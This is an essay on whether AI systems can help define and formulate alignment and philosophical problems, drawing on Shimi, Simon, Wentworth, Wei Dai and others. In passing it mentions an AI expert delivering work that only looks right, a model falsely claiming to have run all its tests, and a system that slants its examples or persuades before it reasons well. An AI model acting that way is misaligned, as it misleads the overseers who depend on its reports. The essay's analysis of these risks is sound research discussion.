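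Another alignment researcher, Adam Shimi, suggested in 2021 that the field divide its work into three kinds: defining the terms of the problem, exploring what the definitions imply, and solving the problem they describe. He began with the goal "make AIs well-behaved". Researchers first have to define "AIs", perhaps as language models that answer questions, and "well-behaved". They then explore these definitions, because a definition's consequences are rarely obvious, as Lakatos's students found. Any proposed solution assumes some definition of both terms, and Shimi wanted authors to state theirs.

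Shimi preferred to let several definitions of the problem compete while other researchers tried to solve each version, rather than wait for perfect definitions. He warned that if researchers concentrate on understanding one basic concept, such as agency, they may take decades or centuries, as fundamental concepts often have. If they fix the definitions now, they may make steady progress on the wrong problem.

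The second shortcut is tempting because a precise problem is much easier to work on. Shimi (2022), in *Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment*, lists assumptions that make other kinds of engineering manageable and that researchers could easily adopt without noticing. Bridge designers know roughly the largest load their bridge will carry, and cryptographers assume limits on an attacker's computing power, but nobody knows such a limit for the abilities of future AI systems. Researchers also usually study a system in isolation, but a clever attacker uses whatever their description of it left out. For example, people have extracted secret keys from computer chips by measuring how much power the chips use.

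These faults lie in the formulation, because even a perfect solution to the simplified problem would have them. Shimi accepts studying simpler versions as steps towards the real problem. He also accepts a solution that assumes a limit, if somebody shows that the limit is real or finds a way to enforce it. For example, a bank vault that resists an hour of drilling is a good design if a guard comes by every half hour, but may not be otherwise.

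### A vague question in Milwaukee

Whether AI systems could do this work depends partly on what sort of work it is. People often credit new questions to a flash of insight. The nineteenth-century philosopher William Whewell wrote of "happy thoughts" that no rule can produce. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery*, most twentieth-century philosophers of science left such thoughts to psychologists and studied only how scientists test ideas.

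Simon (1987) disagreed in *The Scientist as Problem Solver*. He thought scientists find problems by the same kind of search they use to solve them, and gave an example from his student days. In 1935, he studied how the city of Milwaukee divided its recreation budget between maintaining playgrounds and paying the people who led activities there. According to his economics courses, the last dollar spent on each should do equal good. But nobody decided that way, and Simon could not see how anyone could, because there was no way to compare a better playground with a better activity leader.

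This led Simon to ask how people decide when they cannot measure what they are trying to maximise. He noticed that the officials responsible for playgrounds and those responsible for activities each wanted more money for their own area. Each group had replaced an impossible question with a smaller one that it could answer. Over the next twenty years, Simon developed this into the theory that people look for options that are good enough because they cannot find the best. He says he never needed another problem, because he kept finding smaller ones within this one.

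Simon could see the problem because he had a theory that made a prediction and a city that did not fit it. Someone without the theory would have found the budget disputes natural. Simon and Deepak Kulkarni developed KEKADA, a program that imitates how the biochemist Hans Krebs discovered the way the body makes urea. It forms expectations, flags results that do not match them as surprising, and looks for explanations.

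Another of Simon's programs, BACON, searched for laws in numerical data, and an example shows its strength and its limits. Suppose we give it each planet's distance D from the sun and the time P it takes to orbit it, both relative to the Earth's. For Jupiter, D = 5.2 and P = 11.86.

- D and P rise together, so BACON tries their ratio. D/P is 1 for the Earth and about 0.44 for Jupiter.
- The ratio falls as D rises, so it multiplies the two. D²/P is 1 for the Earth and about 2.28 for Jupiter.
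- This new quantity rises as D/P falls, so it multiplies those. D³/P² is 1 for the Earth and, apart from rounding, 1 for Jupiter.

A quantity that stays the same is a law, in this case Kepler's third law of planetary motion. The search uses only simple rules, but someone had already chosen distance and time as the quantities to compare and had measured them accurately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point, that people usually have to define what a scientific search should cover before any program can begin. Simon acknowledged that he had not worked out what KEKADA would need to discover his own Milwaukee question.

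The philosopher Carl Hempel objected more generally that a computer could never devise new concepts because it was confined to those in its programming language. His objection is less persuasive than it was in 1985. A language model can define a new word and use it consistently, and mathematicians also build new concepts out of old ones. Cantor, for example, defined the size of an infinite collection using only the idea of pairing things off. The harder question is whether AI systems can tell a useful new concept from a useless one, and whether people can recognize when an AI system has done so.

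### The client who does not know what to ask for

*Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (Wentworth, 2023) begins with a comic video in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert tries to explain that this is impossible, and the client concludes that it can be done in principle. On a flat sheet of paper, no more than two lines can be mutually perpendicular. In Nickles's terms, the constraints contradict one another, but the client knows too little geometry to see it.

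Wentworth thinks that developers who ask AI systems to solve alignment would be like a client who brings an expert a partly confused request. An honest expert might ignore the confused parts and guess what the client needs, but might guess wrong. A less honest one might deliver something that looks right. The client could not solve the problem by hiring a better expert, since it takes some expertise to tell experts from confident amateurs. Training has the same difficulty, because people who cannot recognise good thinking about alignment cannot consistently reward it.

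In one of Wentworth's examples, somebody asks a simple language model whether people will be happy with the results of an action it has proposed. Researchers examine its internal workings and correctly report that it is not plotting anything, only predicting what text usually follows such a question. Their manager therefore trusts the answer, but an answer produced this way has no particular connection with what the action will do. Everyone has done their job, and the mistake is in the question. Wentworth expects real mistakes to be subtler.

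Better tools would help only to some extent. Wentworth mentions an aircraft whose pilots kept retracting the landing gear by mistake because its lever was next to an identical one for the flaps. Designers fixed this by putting a small rubber wheel on the landing-gear lever, which they could do because they knew which mistake pilots were making. Designing a tool for delegating alignment research requires knowing which mistakes its users will make, and that also takes expertise in alignment. Wentworth therefore advises people to learn more about alignment themselves, and he expects even incomplete knowledge to make them better clients.

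A reviewer of the post replied that understanding an idea is easier than inventing it, so a client can benefit from an expert who knows more. An AI system could also learn to explain its answers as helpfully as possible. But the reviewer cautioned that developers would have to know that a system that explains familiar topics well would also explain alignment well, which they cannot test if they don't understand alignment. The reviewer concluded that reckless developers would get advice that suited their recklessness, but that outsourcing could be of some use to developers who moved slowly and thought hard about each proposal.

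People routinely hire lawyers, surgeons and engineers whose work they could not do themselves, so other critics say that Wentworth's argument proves too much. But those clients usually know roughly what they want, and courts, professional bodies and other customers have already identified many of the bad practitioners. The client who asks for the seven lines, by contrast, needs help with the request itself. Even so, an expert who proves that the lines are impossible has helped a great deal, and the client can follow the proof with a ruler and a sheet of paper. Whether people can outsource problem formulation therefore depends on how often an expert's corrections are as easy to check as that one.

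### Hands and philosophy

Many of the vague questions in alignment, such as what people value or what counts as deception, are philosophical. *The Fundamental Problem of Philosophy* describes philosophy as what remained after physics, biology and other subjects found agreed methods and became separate disciplines. This suggests that philosophy's record is better than it looks, because its successes now belong to other subjects. For example, the definition of a procedure now opens many computer science textbooks. The paper's description also means that the questions left in philosophy are the ones that have gone longest without agreement.

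Wei Dai (2019), in *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, similarly describes philosophy as what people do with questions for which they have no established method. Philosophical debates can always continue with another argument, whereas a proof ends a mathematical one. Dai compares philosophy to a machine that may keep changing its answer. For example, a machine could print "Goldbach's conjecture is true", check the even numbers one by one, and change its answer to "false" if it finds a counterexample. Its final answer is certain to be right, but if the printed answer is still "true" after a million years, nobody can tell whether it is final. Philosophers may likewise reach the truth without ever knowing that they have.

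Dai divides philosophical work into proposing ideas, judging them, and changing how one does both in light of earlier ideas. Developers could train a model to imitate how people judge ideas, then search for the ideas it rates highest. But there are few examples of original philosophers at work from which a model could learn to propose ideas, and the way a philosopher's outlook changes over the years is mostly hidden. Dai sees no way to be confident that a system could do without proposing ideas and changing its approach in these ways. For example, Turing's main step was to ask what a person does when calculating, and a system that only judged existing definitions would not have suggested that question.

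Wei Dai's *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* (2024) compared philosophy with drawing hands, which image generators then did very badly. Dai argued that developers would solve the problem of hands, because anyone can see when a hand has six fingers and photographers can easily take more pictures. But good philosophy is scarce, nobody can quickly produce more of it, and people disagree about which examples are good. Dai later added that image generators had become much better at hands, as this reasoning would predict.

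A reader objected that people would notice if AI systems were bad at philosophy and would not rely on them, just as nobody would employ an AI mathematician that was bad at mathematics. But people can tell when an AI system is bad at mathematics because mathematics has proofs. Dai mostly replied that he was uncertain, and that this uncertainty leaves considerable room for risk. He also worried that AI systems might become good at persuasion first, leaving people with no defence against bad philosophical arguments.

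### The case for AI philosophers

Philosophers have started to test how useful AI is. Clay and Ontiveros argue in *Metaphilosophy* that AI tools could affect philosophy as much as the invention of writing did, and that philosophers ought to help develop them. But Dan Kaufman complained on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2026) that colleagues who use AI in their research defend it with claims ranging from "it's no different from a spelling checker" to a promise of intellectual immortality. Neither reaction is good evidence of the quality of philosophy done with AI.

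In *Can AI do philosophy?*, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog argues that people know many things they cannot verify, for example that a star still exists after it moves out of sight for ever. He also argues that evolution did not select people for philosophical ability, which came with general intelligence, so AI systems might gain it the same way. He rates current models somewhere below doctoral students in philosophy but above most undergraduates. He puts the chance that people could in principle build AI systems that find the right answers to important moral questions at about 60 per cent.

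His main proposal is to train AI systems in stages. Recognizing that Derek Parfit, a leading moral philosopher, did excellent work is easier than doing work of that quality. Human philosophers could therefore train AI systems that are somewhat better at philosophy than they are, those systems could train better ones, and so on. At each stage, the judges would assess the quality of the reasoning, not whether they agreed with the conclusion. If separately trained systems converged on an answer, that would be some evidence for it.

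The ladder works only if every step does. If each step has a 10 per cent chance of rewarding an impressive mistake, and no later step corrects it, the chance that ten steps all succeed is 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent. Readers of Parfit can also draw on decades of published criticism, which would not exist for an AI philosopher's latest argument. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that the ladder might lead to several equally skilful philosophers who never agree, such as a perfect Kantian and a perfect utilitarian.

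He thinks a plan by the researcher Carl Shulman is more promising. Developers would train several AI systems to reason in different ways, for example by giving more or less weight to simplicity or to intuition. They would score the systems on questions with checkable answers, in science or forecasting, and then ask the best one about questions that have none. The advantage is that nobody needs to recognise good philosophy. But two ways of reasoning can do equally well on every checkable question and disagree about the others, in which case the scores would not show which to trust. In the same way, two explanations of the man's walk to the bakery fitted everything he did until the bakery moved.

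Both plans aim at whole systems that people could trust about philosophy. Problem formulation may need less, because people can use a proposal without trusting its source. Suppose that researchers want to define deception, and an AI system helps by suggesting definitions and trying to break them:

- "Deceiving is saying something false." A weather forecaster who is honestly mistaken is a counterexample.
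- "Deceiving is saying something one believes to be false." An actor on stage does this, and deceives nobody.
- "Deceiving is saying something one believes to be false in order to be believed." The model that ran two tests out of ten and said "I ran the tests" would pass as honest.

Thinking of these cases takes some imagination, but almost anybody can judge them. So an AI system could help people reject definitions even if they would not trust it to choose one. AI systems could also do much of the exploring that Shimi describes. If researchers write two definitions formally, an AI system might prove them equivalent or find a case that only one covers, and Lean could check the result. Part of the evidence for Turing's definition was an equivalence proof.

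The method works only where people agree about the cases, and a long series of rejected definitions does not guarantee that the next will be right. If several copies of one model propose similar definitions, their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement between Church and Turing, since the copies learned from the same texts. A system that favoured one definition could also choose its examples accordingly, so the method still depends on the system's honesty.

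AI Impacts' *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom* proposes formalising the skill itself, which it describes as dividing a subject into the right higher-level concepts. Physicists can mostly ignore psychology, for example, because earlier thinkers drew the boundary between the two fields well. If someone could say exactly what makes such a division good, a computer could search for good ones. But "what makes a division good?" is another vague question, and whoever answers it will have to do so without the computer search.

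Carlsmith's *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* suggests a different order of work, first automating the research that people can test and then using those systems to help automate conceptual research. Carlsmith does not think people can avoid the second stage altogether. His *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* argues that AI systems will meet philosophical questions that people cannot answer for them. An assistant that has to decide whether an unforeseen case counts as deception is already doing some philosophy.

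### What AI systems have done so far

There is little direct evidence about whether AI systems can formulate problems, because most measures of AI research start after the problem has been chosen. In Anthropic's two studies of AI agents, for example, people chose the problems and the scores before the agents started. The agents' success shows that they can find good methods once people have defined success. The TASTE benchmark is more relevant, because choosing between research proposals partly means choosing between questions. On that benchmark, the best model agreed with experienced researchers only slightly more often than chance.

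The same unevenness appears in mathematics. AI systems have refuted precise conjectures, as a student does with the picture frame in Lakatos's story, and their counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture and to Erdős's conjecture of 1931 are impressive. It is much harder to find examples of the next step in the story, where somebody invents a concept that explains the exceptions. Astra refuted Erdős's conjecture, but Bloom found the more natural way to state the argument.

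Researchers could test this step directly by training a model only on texts written before 1936 and asking it to say exactly what a procedure is. Judges could then try to prove that the model's definition is equivalent to Turing's, rather than rely on taste. The test would be hard to run because much less text survives from before 1936 than developers now use for training, and a few modern pages included by mistake could reveal the answer. It also covers only concepts whose examples people already agreed on. For "deception" or "what a person wants", judges would first have to settle the disputed cases.
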